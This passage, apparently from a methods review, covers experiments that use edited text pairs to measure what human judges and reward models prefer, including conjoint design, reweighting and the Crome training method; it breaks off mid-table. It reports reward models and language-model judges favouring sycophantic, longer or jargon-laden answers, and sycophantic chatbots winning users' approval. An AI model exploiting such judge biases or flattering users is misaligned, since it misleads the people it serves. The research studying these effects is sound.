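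The reweighted rows are less certain than they look. De la Cuesta and colleagues simulated new experiments with realistic candidates rather than running them. The simulations used a statistical model fitted to the original choices and assumed it was correct, so the intervals leave out any error in the model. When they estimated the effects directly from the real choices, the results for both offices together were similar, at −2.9 points for Republicans and +2.8 for Democrats. But the intervals ran from −6.4 to 0.6 and from −0.2 to 5.9, so neither effect is clearly different from zero.

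Splitting the original results by party would not have been enough. For Democrats running for Congress, the candidate's party accounted for less than a fifth of the gap between the uniform and the realistic estimates. Defense policy accounted for 1.6 of the about 6.3 points, mostly because real Democrats' positions are so far from an even split. The rest came from many small mismatches.

The "real" distribution is also an approximation. For example, according to the appendix, a legislator's approval rating is based on the margin in the previous election, and policy expertise on the committee where the legislator had the most seniority. The legislators had also won their elections, unlike most candidates. De la Cuesta and colleagues repeated the analysis with data on candidates' race, gender and experience, and found similar results.

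### Generating texts in realistic proportions

It is better to get the proportions right before collecting any choices. De la Cuesta and colleagues propose three designs for this, which also apply to generated texts.

| Design | How the researcher sets the attributes | What the researcher must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Draws whole combinations at their real frequencies | How often each combination occurs |
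| Marginal | Draws each attribute separately at its real frequency | How often each attribute occurs; assumes no interactions among three or more attributes |
| Mixed | Gives the target attribute equal probabilities and draws the others as combinations | How often each combination of the other attributes occurs |

The joint design reproduces the real correlations between attributes, some of which can bias a simple comparison. Suppose 60% of real long answers are lists, but only 10% of short ones are. Comparing all lists with all other answers would then confuse the effect of lists with that of length. The analyst corrects this by weighting each text by one divided by the probability of its format given its length. A short list gets a weight of 10 and a short answer without a list gets 1.1, so a handful of short lists can determine much of the result. The mixed design avoids most of these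 extreme weights by making half the answers of each length into lists, and is usually the best choice for studying one attribute.

The marginal design needs the least information. It assumes that the effect of lists can depend on length and on tone, but not on particular combinations of the two. Under that assumption, the average effect depends only on how common each length and each tone is. A researcher who knows the real frequencies of some combinations can use them to relax the assumption.

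A company that runs a chatbot can estimate these frequencies by labeling a sample of its logged answers, which is much easier than reconstructing the views of legislators. Deciding which answers to count is harder, because the proportions may differ between the company's own users and visitors to Arena, and training can change them. If the developer also trains the chatbot to write longer answers, the share of long answers may rise above a third, and lists will then help on average. The separate effects of +20 and −10 are therefore more useful to publish than either average, because others can apply them to their own proportions.

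Counterfactual pairs have the advantage that, if a researcher samples real responses at random and rewrites each one, the attributes that aren't being edited automatically occur in realistic proportions. But people then compare each response only with its own edited copy, whereas real comparisons are between different responses.

### Reweighting choices that already exist

If an experiment has already used the wrong proportions, the analyst can still correct them with weights. Let $P_R$ be the probabilities used in the experiment and $P^*$ those in the target population. A text with target attribute $a$ in setting $x$ gets the weight

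$$w = \frac{1}{P_R(a \mid x)} \times \frac{P^*(x)}{P_R(x)}$$

In the list example, the first factor is the same for every text. The second is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for long answers and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for short ones. Weighting by these factors changes the average from +5 to −4.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it partly discards the texts with low weights. A standard formula gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted texts that would be about as informative:

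$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 12,000 texts, half of them long, the effective sample size is about 8,800. That loss is tolerable, but it compounds with each mismatched attribute. If ten independent attributes each had the same mismatch as length, the effective sample size would be about 550.

For experiments with many attributes, de la Cuesta and colleagues instead fit a model that estimates how much each other attribute changes the target attribute's effect, and average the estimates using the real frequencies. This approach needs only the frequency of each attribute, but like the marginal design, it assumes that no three attributes interact. They tested this assumption in the gender data by adding interactions among gender, party and each policy position, and the estimates barely changed. To reduce noise, their method can also merge values with similar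 effects, such as neighboring ages. It uses one half of the data to decide what to merge and the other half to estimate the effects, then swaps the halves.

Neither method can safely recover a combination that the experiment left out. If no judge saw a short list, we would have to assume the −10.

### Combinations that nobody would meet

Researchers often create odd combinations of features when they try to change one and hold the rest fixed. Consider the earlier instruction, "Reinitialize the router and wait until the indicator turns green." A rewriter asked to make it warmer without changing its length, technical vocabulary or content might write "Reinitialize the router, dear friend, and await the green indicator." The new version still has ten words and gives the same instructions, but no support agent writes like this. If judges reject it, they may be reacting to the odd phrasing rather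 than the warmth.

Dafoe and colleagues call this the plausibility constraint. The more background details a scenario specifies, the more likely readers are to find it implausible. Their example is a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal cases, which has no counterpart in reality. Researchers can remove such scenarios, but each added detail leaves fewer plausible ones. If each detail ruled out a fifth of the remaining scenarios, only 11% would be left after ten details. The study would then measure the effect in an unusual subset of scenarios, although its description might still sound general.

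Naming a real case is another way to fix many details at once. When Dafoe and two colleagues named Iran as the country in a scenario, respondents' background beliefs became more alike, but some differences remained. Respondents could still suppose that other things about Iran had changed in the scenario. A study of text pairs could similarly attribute both texts to a named chatbot, but judges might wonder why that chatbot had suddenly become so warm.

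Market researchers have long had to deal with odd combinations of attributes, such as the best features at the lowest price. Their software lets them prohibit particular pairs of attribute values so that respondents never see them together. *Specifying Prohibitions*, a guide from the software vendor Sawtooth Software, calls unnecessary or excessive prohibitions one of the most common mistakes. Prohibitions make the attributes correlated, which makes their separate effects harder to estimate. Conjointly's *How to prohibit pairs of levels from showing together* warns that too many prohibitions can make the effects impossible to tell apart.

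Suppose a researcher excludes short answers with lists because they seem silly. All the remaining answers with lists are long, while half the answers without lists are short. If length by itself adds 6 points, a simple comparison will put the effect of lists at 23 points instead of 20, because it includes half the effect of length. Comparing only long answers gives the correct 20, but the experiment can no longer show that lists harm short answers, which is the most important result for a developer who plans to use lists everywhere.

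Sawtooth Software notes that prohibiting any pair of values makes it impossible to estimate the interaction between those two attributes. Prohibiting only a combination of three values is less harmful, since every pair still appears. Another option is to merge the two attributes into one, with values such as "short without a list", "long without a list" and "long with a list". This explicitly excludes the odd combination, but each original attribute no longer has its own overall effect.

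Sawtooth prefers to show respondents the unlikely products and ask them to answer as if the products were available. *CBC Prohibitions*, another of its guides, advises analysts to leave unrealistic products out of the later market simulation rather than out of the survey. According to *Specifying Prohibitions in CVA Studies*, judgments of products that a client would never sell often improve the estimates for products it might sell. This claim is about a method that adds up the values of a product's features, so it only seems to contradict de la Cuesta and colleagues. Every judgment is informative about every product if the features don't interact, but if they do, judgments of unrealistic products can bias the estimates for realistic ones.

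It also matters how odd the combination is. *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs* (2025) distinguishes atypical combinations from nonsensical ones. A short list is atypical, but judges can still say whether they like it. A very polite answer with no text is nonsensical, so the researcher has to exclude it.

### Texts that nobody would write

Some methods of generating texts damage the wording. For example, feature steering, which strengthens a concept inside a language model as it writes, can do this. Feldman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite grade the coherence of steered replies from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that no human could have written the reply in that context, for example because it was stuck in a loop or suddenly switched languages, and a 3 meant that it read like a normal human reply. They told the grader to ignore insults and tone, so a fluent insult could still get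 a 3.

The researchers steered three models at early, middle and late layers, which are successive stages of each model's computation. The steering score in the table is higher when the concept grows strongly and steadily as the steering increases.

| Model | Steering score: early / middle / late | Coherence: early / middle / late |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.44 / 1.71 / 0.92 | 2.59 / 2.41 / 2.51 |
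| Llama 3.1 | 0.81 / 1.47 / 0.80 | 2.33 / 2.29 / 2.54 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.37 / 1.71 / 1.45 | 2.51 / 2.25 / 2.43 |

In all three models, steering worked best at the middle layers, and coherence was lowest there. The differences in coherence are small, but the averages include weakly steered replies and exclude those the grader marked invalid, so they probably understate how much strong steering reduces coherence. No humans checked the coherence scores.

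Discarding the broken replies can itself introduce bias. If strong steering tends to break replies to complicated prompts, the remaining steered replies will mostly answer simple ones. Feldman and colleagues guard against this by keeping only source texts that produced usable replies with both high and low levels of the concept. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result applies only to prompts that still produce usable replies under steering.

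A coherent text can still be unlike anything people write. For example, one model steered towards Marxism responded to a political ad about schools and health care with fluent praise for the candidate's "fight against capitalism", which few viewers of that ad would have written.

Another possible measure is whether readers think a person wrote the text. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They said which answer seemed more human and which they would rather like or endorse. In 134 comparisons, participants judged the ordinary AI answer more human only 6.7% of the time but preferred it 60.4% of the time. So in more than half the comparisons, they preferred the AI answer even though they thought the real one was more human. The researchers acknowledge that asking both questions together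 may have influenced the responses.

This result suggests that seeming human is a poor test of whether a text is good enough to use. For a chatbot study, the better test of realism is whether a chatbot might plausibly have written the text, because real chatbot answers often don't seem human either. The result doesn't show that unnatural texts are harmless, since the AI answers in this study were presumably fluent and the participants compared whole answers rather than edited copies.

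Zhang and colleagues also measured the realism of whole collections of texts. They scored answers on logic, emotion and expression, and compared the distributions of scores for AI and real answers. When they asked language models for answers that would get more votes, the models added more explicit reasoning. In the real data, which covered 1.17 million answers, the more popular answers had slightly less of it. A formula fitted to the AI answers to predict their intended popularity ranked other AI answers almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95) but could not rank real answers (−0.07). These correlations don't show what causes votes, but they show that generated texts can follow a consistent pattern that doesn't hold for real ones.

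### Unrealistic texts on purpose

Arguably, an experiment does not need to resemble the world if its purpose is to explain how people judge. De la Cuesta and colleagues accept this for some studies, such as research on tax plans that no legislature would pass but that were essential for testing a theory of what voters want. The same reasoning applies to preferences about text. When two attributes always occur together, as accuracy and length might, a researcher has to create the missing combinations to learn which of the two matters to judges.

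A second reason for developers to study rare texts is that training a chatbot with a reward model may push it towards answers that hardly exist today, such as very long lists of compliments. Developers need to know whether people would like such answers, but an average over current answers would give them almost no weight.

Both arguments seem right, but they justify only unusual combinations, not unnatural wording. If a judge laughs at "dear friend" in a router manual, we learn little about how people respond to warmth. Researchers who create unusual texts still have to choose how often each profile appears, because an average over imaginary texts depends on the profile distribution as much as an average over real texts does.

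De la Cuesta and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Peterson (2017), in which 1,059 people chose between candidates after seeing each candidate's party and between one and nine other details. Peterson wanted to know whether voters rely on party because they lack other information. De la Cuesta and colleagues couldn't answer that question using a real distribution of details, so they compared two invented ones. If each detail appears 20% of the time, sharing the respondent's party raises a candidate's chance of winning the vote by 62 points. If each appears 80% of the time, the effect is 38 points. Most of this difference, which a single average would have hidden, comes from the candidates' positions on abortion and government spending. This suggests that voters partly use party to guess those positions.

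A study of generated texts could make a similar comparison if a separate group of readers first rated how likely a chatbot would be to write each text. If the target attribute has about the same effect in the likely and the unlikely texts, the unrealistic ones probably did little to distort the results. If the effects differ, the researcher should report them separately, and a developer deciding how to change the current chatbot should rely on the effect in the likely texts.

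## What have generated pairs shown about human judges so far?

Most experiments with edited texts use reward models as judges because their judgments cost almost nothing. Much of what researchers know about people's preferences therefore comes from ordinary preference data, which contain unedited responses. These data suggest that people like long, confident and well-formatted answers. In the few experiments where people judged generated texts, they also preferred well-formatted ones, but they preferred the longer text in one experiment and the shorter text in another.

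### What ordinary preference data suggest

The operators of Arena have tried for years to separate style from substance. In 2024, when the site was called Chatbot Arena, they began adjusting its rankings for formatting, and in 2025 they added an adjustment for sentiment, as Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) mention in *Feedback Forensics*. A standard adjustment of this kind adds a style term to the Bradley–Terry model:

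$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A - r_B) + \beta (s_A - s_B)]}}$$

Here $r$ is the score of the AI model that wrote the response, $s$ measures a style feature such as length, and $\beta$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The ranking uses only $r$. But $\beta$ may include more than the effect of style. If AI models write longer answers to questions they answer more accurately, $\beta$ will include part of the effect of accuracy, and models that write long answers will be ranked too low.

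Findeis and colleagues looked for such associations in 10,000 English conversations from the site between June and August 2024. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which response in each pair showed more of a trait, and compared its answers with people's votes. In every 100 pairs, the response with more structured formatting won about 17 more than it lost. The margin was 16 for the more verbose response, 11 for the more factually correct one and 10 for the more confident one. Responses that acknowledged more uncertainty lost about 5 more than they won. In another dataset, where several groups judged the same responses, the margin for verbosity was 30 to 32 among experts, 37 among other people and 38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers say votes "encourage" a trait, but explain that they mean only a correlation.

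Chen and colleagues (October 2026) had better data for ruling out other explanations. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 AI models on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared responses that the same person received to the same prompt, and adjusted for the AI model and the response's position on the screen. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. A response that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with a rating 1.9 points higher, and the same increase in refusal language with a rating 2.1 points lower. In later conversation turns, where both responses came from the same AI model, the difference associated with length was only 1.8 points.

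These adjustments cannot show that people reward length itself. In the same data, people who chose a response longer than the alternatives also perceived it as more factual and informative. Some longer responses probably were more informative, and the twelve features measure that only crudely, by counting numbers and capitalized words. Chen and colleagues say that their design supports only conditional associations and propose an experiment that varies the features directly.

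Another analysis of PRISM reached a different answer by measuring different features. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning and nuance were the strongest predictors of a high rating, while responses with personal stories scored lower. Its estimates imply that a 10-percentage-point rise in a classifier's probability that a response is reasoned and nuanced raises the odds of the top rating by about 11%. (The paper says 18%, but this is an overstatement that comes from dividing the effect of a 100-point rise by ten.) Kyrychenko and colleagues did not measure length, and Chen and colleagues did not measure reasoning directly. Since giving reasons takes more words, the two studies may be attributing the high ratings of the same responses to different features.

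Associations with sycophancy are also hard to interpret. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in three preference datasets, including Arena's, the responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. But the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so people may have preferred those responses because they were right.

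### Five attributes tested on people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Anirudh Bharadwaj and three colleagues, is the broadest test of human judges with generated pairs. They studied length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For the first three, they used 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language-processing research, most of them written by people.

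GPT-4o answered each question and made the pairs by double rewriting, so judges compared a first rewrite that had the attribute with a second that didn't. Three people judged each pair. Each chose a text or called a tie and explained why, and the majority decided the result. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expertise. The other judges were Americans and Britons recruited online through Prolific.

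The table shows how often people and four reward models picked the text with more of the attribute.

| Attribute | People | Reward models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | about 90% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower than people |
| Length | 34% | 60% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |
| Vagueness | much lower than the reward models | about 61% |

With 100 pairs, a share near one half has a 95% margin of error of

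$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.098$$

or about 10 percentage points either way. The real margins are slightly wider for most attributes, because Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split, which left between 85 and 98. People's dislike of the jargon and of the longer answers is still clear, since both shares are well below half. The result for sycophancy is much less informative. If the true share were 60%, sycophancy would be worth 0.4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, and this study could easily have missed it.

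Majority voting also makes preferences look stronger than they are. If each judge independently has an 80% chance of picking the structured text, it wins the majority vote about 90% of the time. By the same calculation, individual judges would pick the jargon about 30% of the time and the longer text about 39% of the time. This assumes all pairs are alike, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but the direction of the correction is right.

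The language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also served as judges. They picked the sycophantic text about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These models are old by now, so the gap may be different for newer ones.

The reward models chose the sycophantic text about as often as people did overall, but often on different pairs. They disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human votes, but a reward model can still match people's average and be wrong about which sycophantic answers they like.

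### What the human results depend on

The 50% result shows how bystanders react to mild agreement with a stranger, so flattery may still work on a chatbot's users, who are usually the ones it agrees with. The judges were reading answers to someone else's question. An answer that praises an imaginary user for doubting modern art does not flatter a judge who never expressed that doubt, and may annoy one who likes modern art. GPT-4o also had instructions not to be "over the top".

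The length result depends on how GPT-4o lengthened the answers, and the instruction to make each answer longer and change nothing else encourages padding. The jargon result has a similar limitation because the second rewrite had to replace technical terms with words a non-expert could easily understand. Judges therefore compared jargon with deliberately plain language rather than with an ordinary answer, and their choices probably combine a dislike of jargon with a liking for simple explanations.

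For vagueness, one rewrite had to cover many aspects of a topic without detail, and the other had to cover the most relevant one in depth. The two texts therefore differ in breadth as well as precision. In addition, the judges were researchers who had written that a preference for vague answers to scientific questions would be "a clear flaw". Outside experts should repeat this part of the study.

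The published instructions for structure also appear to contain a mistake. The second rewrite should remove the structure, but the instruction printed for it is the one for removing agreeable language. This is probably a copying error in the appendix. If the researchers used that instruction, the 90% measures something other than structure. Anyone relying on that figure should check the published pairs.

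Bharadwaj and colleagues summarize the five attributes with two average correlations: −0.12 between an attribute and people's choices, and +0.36 between an attribute and a strong reward model's choices. The −0.12 averages strong reactions in opposite directions, so it doesn't mean that people mildly dislike each attribute. If exactly one text in each pair has the attribute and a share $p$ of the choices go to it, the correlation is about $2p - 1$, so a share of 90% corresponds to +0.8 and a share of 21% to about −0.6. Replacing jargon with an attribute that people like could make the average positive.

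### Why edited and natural pairs disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the public preference dataset used to train the four reward models. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, the correlations with the recorded choices were about the same as in the edited pairs. The results for structure and jargon differed. When only one of two natural responses was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, compared with about 90% in the edited pairs. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, compared with 21% in the edited pairs.

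The researchers suggest that people notice an attribute more when it is isolated. This could explain the result for structure, because a mild preference might become stronger when the two texts differ in little else. Majority voting would also account for some of the increase. But greater attention alone doesn't explain why a slight preference for jargon would become a strong dislike, or why the other three correlations hardly changed even though the rewriting isolated those attributes too.

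Confounding better explains the result for jargon. In natural responses, technical terms often come with expertise, and people may put up with the terms to get the expertise. The edited pairs remove most of the difference in expertise, because both texts come from the same answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues also mention this possibility, because attributes in natural data occur alongside uncontrolled factors.

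However, the questions and the comparison texts also changed. A specialist asking a technical question may want jargon, while someone asking a one-sentence question on Arena may not. The natural data also include more than everyday choices, because Skywork contains OffsetBias, a dataset built to counteract known biases in AI judges. A fairer test would take natural responses to a set of questions, edit some of them, and have the same people judge both kinds of pair. If people preferred jargon in the natural pairs and rejected it in the edited ones, differences in the questions could not explain the reversal.

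### Receptive replies and longer legal documents

More recently, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) edited the tone of moral advice in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Every reply told the poster that they were in the wrong. A language model then rewrote each reply to be more receptive, which means showing that the writer had considered the poster's view while still disagreeing with it. The rewrites kept the verdict and changed the length by an average of 6.5 words for human-written replies and less than one word for model-written ones.

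The 200 participants each judged five posts and rated both replies from 1 to 7. Receptive rewrites of human-written replies scored 1.50 points higher than the originals (95% interval 1.33 to 1.67). Receptive rewrites of model-written replies scored only 0.13 points higher (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24). Rewriting increased receptiveness by a similar amount in both groups, so the size of the edit does not explain the gap.

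Isley and colleagues suggest that model-written replies gained less from being rewritten because they were already receptive. Human judges rated which reply the poster would be more likely to listen to, on a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to 2 (definitely the rewrite). The average was 1.00 when the original was human-written and 0.24 when it was model-written. The preference for the rewrite fell by 0.35 points for each standard deviation increase in the original's receptiveness. Model-written originals were 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than human-written ones, which would account for about 0.5 of the 0.76-point gap.

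That calculation favors their explanation, because the 0.35 comes from pooling human-written and model-written replies and may include other differences between them, such as polish. The researchers acknowledge that the rewrites may also be more fluent. Since people compared originals with single rewrites, general improvements in the writing count towards the 1.50 points. The model-written replies alone give a safer estimate of how much receptiveness adds to a chatbot's answer, and that estimate is small.

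The experiment also suggests that receptiveness can be mistaken for sycophancy. When GPT-5.6 Terra made human-written replies more receptive, they scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy, even though they still told the posters that they were in the wrong. These measures count validation and a positive tone, which are also signs of receptiveness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* likewise instructed GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective. People may like the acknowledgment in such a text but dislike the uncritical agreement, so a share of 50% could result from two effects that cancel.

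The most striking evidence on length comes from lawyers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work, such as briefs and checklists, at three intended levels of quality. The better version was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. In some pairs, the researchers therefore replaced the weaker document with a new one that exceeded the best document's length by about as much as the old one had fallen short of it. Twelve lawyers made 300 judgments of revised versions of pairs they had already judged, and the best document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

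The researchers use a simple model to divide up the original advantage. If $Q$ is the part that stays when the lengths are reversed and $L$ is the part that changes sign, then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

which gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About two thirds of the best documents' original advantage therefore went with their length. The 95% interval for $L$, from 0.057 to 0.205, is wide because only twelve lawyers took part.

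As the researchers point out, this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of length. Claude wrote new documents instead of padding the old ones, so the longer documents may contain more useful analysis. That could explain why the lawyers favored length while the judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* disliked it. A lawyer reviewing a contract may want extra issues covered, while someone with a one-sentence question doesn't want the same answer in more words.

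### Assertive, warm and sycophantic chatbots

Other experiments with human judges used new responses or whole conversations, so they are further from counterfactual pairs. Hosking and colleagues had language models write assertive, simple and complex answers as well as the cautious ones. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers than in ordinary ones. A separate group rated the assertive answers slightly higher for overall quality and the cautious answers lowest. But the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so refusals could partly explain the low ratings.

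Complex answers also got slightly higher quality ratings, which seems to conflict with people's dislike of jargon in the edited pairs. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex answers, which may partly explain the higher ratings. The instruction to write like an expert had changed the content as well as the vocabulary. The tasks were also different, and included news summaries and product descriptions.

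Flattery has a better chance of working in experiments where people talk to a chatbot themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

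*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic responses also got higher ratings for quality and trust, and made people more likely to say they would return. But Isley and colleagues note that those responses assigned the user less blame, so people may have rated them higher for the verdict, not the tone. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed their opinions with an AI rated an objective persona as less respectful than sycophantic ones. Together with the 50% for bystanders, these results suggest that sycophancy mainly influences the person it is aimed at. None of these studies tested this by showing the same edited pairs to both users and bystanders.

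The evidence that people prefer warmth is weaker. *Mind the Style* (2026) compares a friendly chatbot with a direct one and finds no significant difference in people's preference ratings, which averaged 3.79 and 3.94. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people found critical responses the least warm, but perceived warmth stopped rising at the higher levels of validation. That experiment measured how warm the responses seemed, which is not the same as how much people liked them.

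### Training on pairs that assume the answer

If generated pairs reveal what people want, training on them should bring a reward model closer to people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with counterfactual data augmentation. They selected Skywork pairs in which neither response had the target attribute and had GPT-4o add it to the losing response. Each new training example pairs the original winner, still labeled as the winner, with the edited loser. They used 500 to 1,000 of these examples per attribute and sometimes added ordinary Arena data.

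Afterwards, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%, though the improvement was uneven. Their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

| Attribute | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
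| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero. The increases for sycophancy and structure could be chance, but the way the new training examples were labelled gives good reason to expect them. No person judged these examples. The researchers assumed that each attribute makes a response worse and always put it in the losing text. This moved the reward models closer to people's preferences on jargon, which people disliked, but further away on structure, which people liked and the models already chose as often as people did.

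The labels can mislead a reward model even if most are correct. Suppose the original winner is 2 points better than the loser, and adding a list to the loser improves it by 1 point. The winner still leads by 1 point and would win 73% of the time, so labeling it the better response is usually correct. But if lists appear only in losing responses, a reward model can learn that lists are bad. The winner and the edited loser differ in quality as well as in the list, so they are not a counterfactual pair.

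Researchers could address this by showing people two versions of the same response, with and without a list, and training on their votes. This would cost more, but a few hundred votes per attribute would at least show whether the assumed direction is right. Bharadwaj and colleagues could have spotted the problem with structure in the votes they had already collected.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a more ambitious method called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these attributes, and the training labels mark the better version as preferred. Assuming that people share this preference is safer than the assumption about structure, since few people would prefer an answer for being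 less accurate.

Crome also trains on ties. It takes two answers and pairs them with an unrelated question, so that neither is of any use, and labels them equally good. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve, the penalty for a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. The reward model learns not to give points for length or polish when the content is irrelevant. This removes the need to list every superficial attribute in advance.

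With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, the version of Crome that compares two responses directly scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. Most of the gain over RRM came from the safety and reasoning questions. Crome also did better than both on 21 of 23 kinds of change that should not affect a response's quality, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Training on the quality edits without ties did worse than every version that included ties.

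These results show that generated pairs can make reward models more robust, but they are not evidence about human judges. A language model chose the attributes and wrote the edits, and GPT-4 compared the responses that different reward models selected. People might, for instance, prefer one of two answers to the wrong question if it is much easier to read. Having people judge a sample of Crome's pairs would show whether they reward the attributes the language model chose, and whether they have no preference in the pairs labeled as ties.

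## Do choices between near-identical texts predict ordinary judgments?

Suppose people judge counterfactual pairs that differ only in whether the answer includes a caveat, and they clearly prefer the answers with one. The effect is real in the experiment, but it may be smaller or absent when someone reads an ordinary answer, because people rarely see two copies of an answer that differ by one sentence. Judges also sometimes choose the text they like less by mistake, and what people choose in a survey can differ from what they do in practice.

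### What a side-by-side comparison draws attention to

In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one ($24 against $20), but students who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they can compare it with another, whereas a torn cover looks bad on its own.

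Hsee calls seeing both options "joint evaluation" and seeing only one "separate evaluation". A counterfactual pair always involves joint evaluation, and many attributes of text, like the number of entries, are hard to judge without a comparison. Someone who reads a 150-word answer has no 100-word version to compare it with, so pairs may exaggerate how much length matters to that reader. An insult, like the torn cover, is easier to judge on its own, so pairs probably exaggerate its effect less.

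Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, model a related problem. In their model, a person's evaluation of an option is a weighted sum over its attributes:

$$V = \sum_{k} \alpha_k u_k, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

Here $u_k$ is how good the option is on attribute $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the attribute's salience, the weight it gets. Fu and Li assume that people consider fewer attributes in an experiment than in life, because researchers show only some of them. The attributes shown then get more weight. If someone normally weighs ten attributes equally, each gets 0.1, but if an experiment shows only four, each gets 0.25 and its effect is two and a half times as large. Changes in salience can also reverse an effect or change which of two attributes looks more important. The model predicts that an attribute's effect will shrink or reverse as researchers add others.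 Fu and Li found support for this in existing data and in new experiments.

A pair of near-identical texts is the extreme case, because only one attribute can help the judge choose. But these pairs would produce more lopsided results than ordinary pairs even if the attribute were equally salient in both, because ordinary texts also differ in other ways. Those differences pull win rates towards 50%, as they did with imperfect rewrites. For example, a text with an attribute worth 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale beats an otherwise identical text 73% of the time, but it beats ordinary texts without it only about 59% of the time if their other differences have a standard deviation of 4 points.

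An analyst who knows how much ordinary responses vary can calculate the 59% from the 73%. Salience is harder to correct for. If reading the texts side by side doubles the attribute's value to 2 points, the pair gives 88%, and the same calculation predicts 68% for ordinary comparisons, although the correct figure is still 59%. The analyst could not detect the doubling from the judges' choices. Either mechanism could help explain why people favored structured text more strongly in edited pairs than in natural ones.

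Researchers can check for a salience effect by showing each judge only one version and asking for a rating, but this takes many more judges. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and the attribute raises them by 0.3 points, a study needs about 700 judges per version for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If each judge rates both versions and the two ratings correlate at 0.8, about 140 judges are enough. The larger study is worth running when the question is about ordinary chatbot users, who mostly read one answer at a time.

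### Judges who contradict themselves

People who see the same choice twice often answer differently. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published conjoint studies with new respondents. After five choices, they showed each respondent the first one again with the two profiles swapped. Respondents picked the same profile 77% of the time on average, ranging from 73% to 81% across the studies. None of the 9,472 people in their surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

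Their model assumes that each respondent has a true preference but reports the opposite with probability $e$. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{repeat agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

If a share $p$ of judges truly prefer a text, the share who choose it is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

An effect is the difference between two such shares. The $e$ at the front cancels, so the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by $1-2e$. Rearranging the first formula gives this factor directly from the repeat agreement:

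$$1 - 2e = \sqrt{2 \times \text{repeat agreement} - 1}$$

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again.

| First judgment | Same response preferred again | Implied $e$ | A true 12-point effect appears as |
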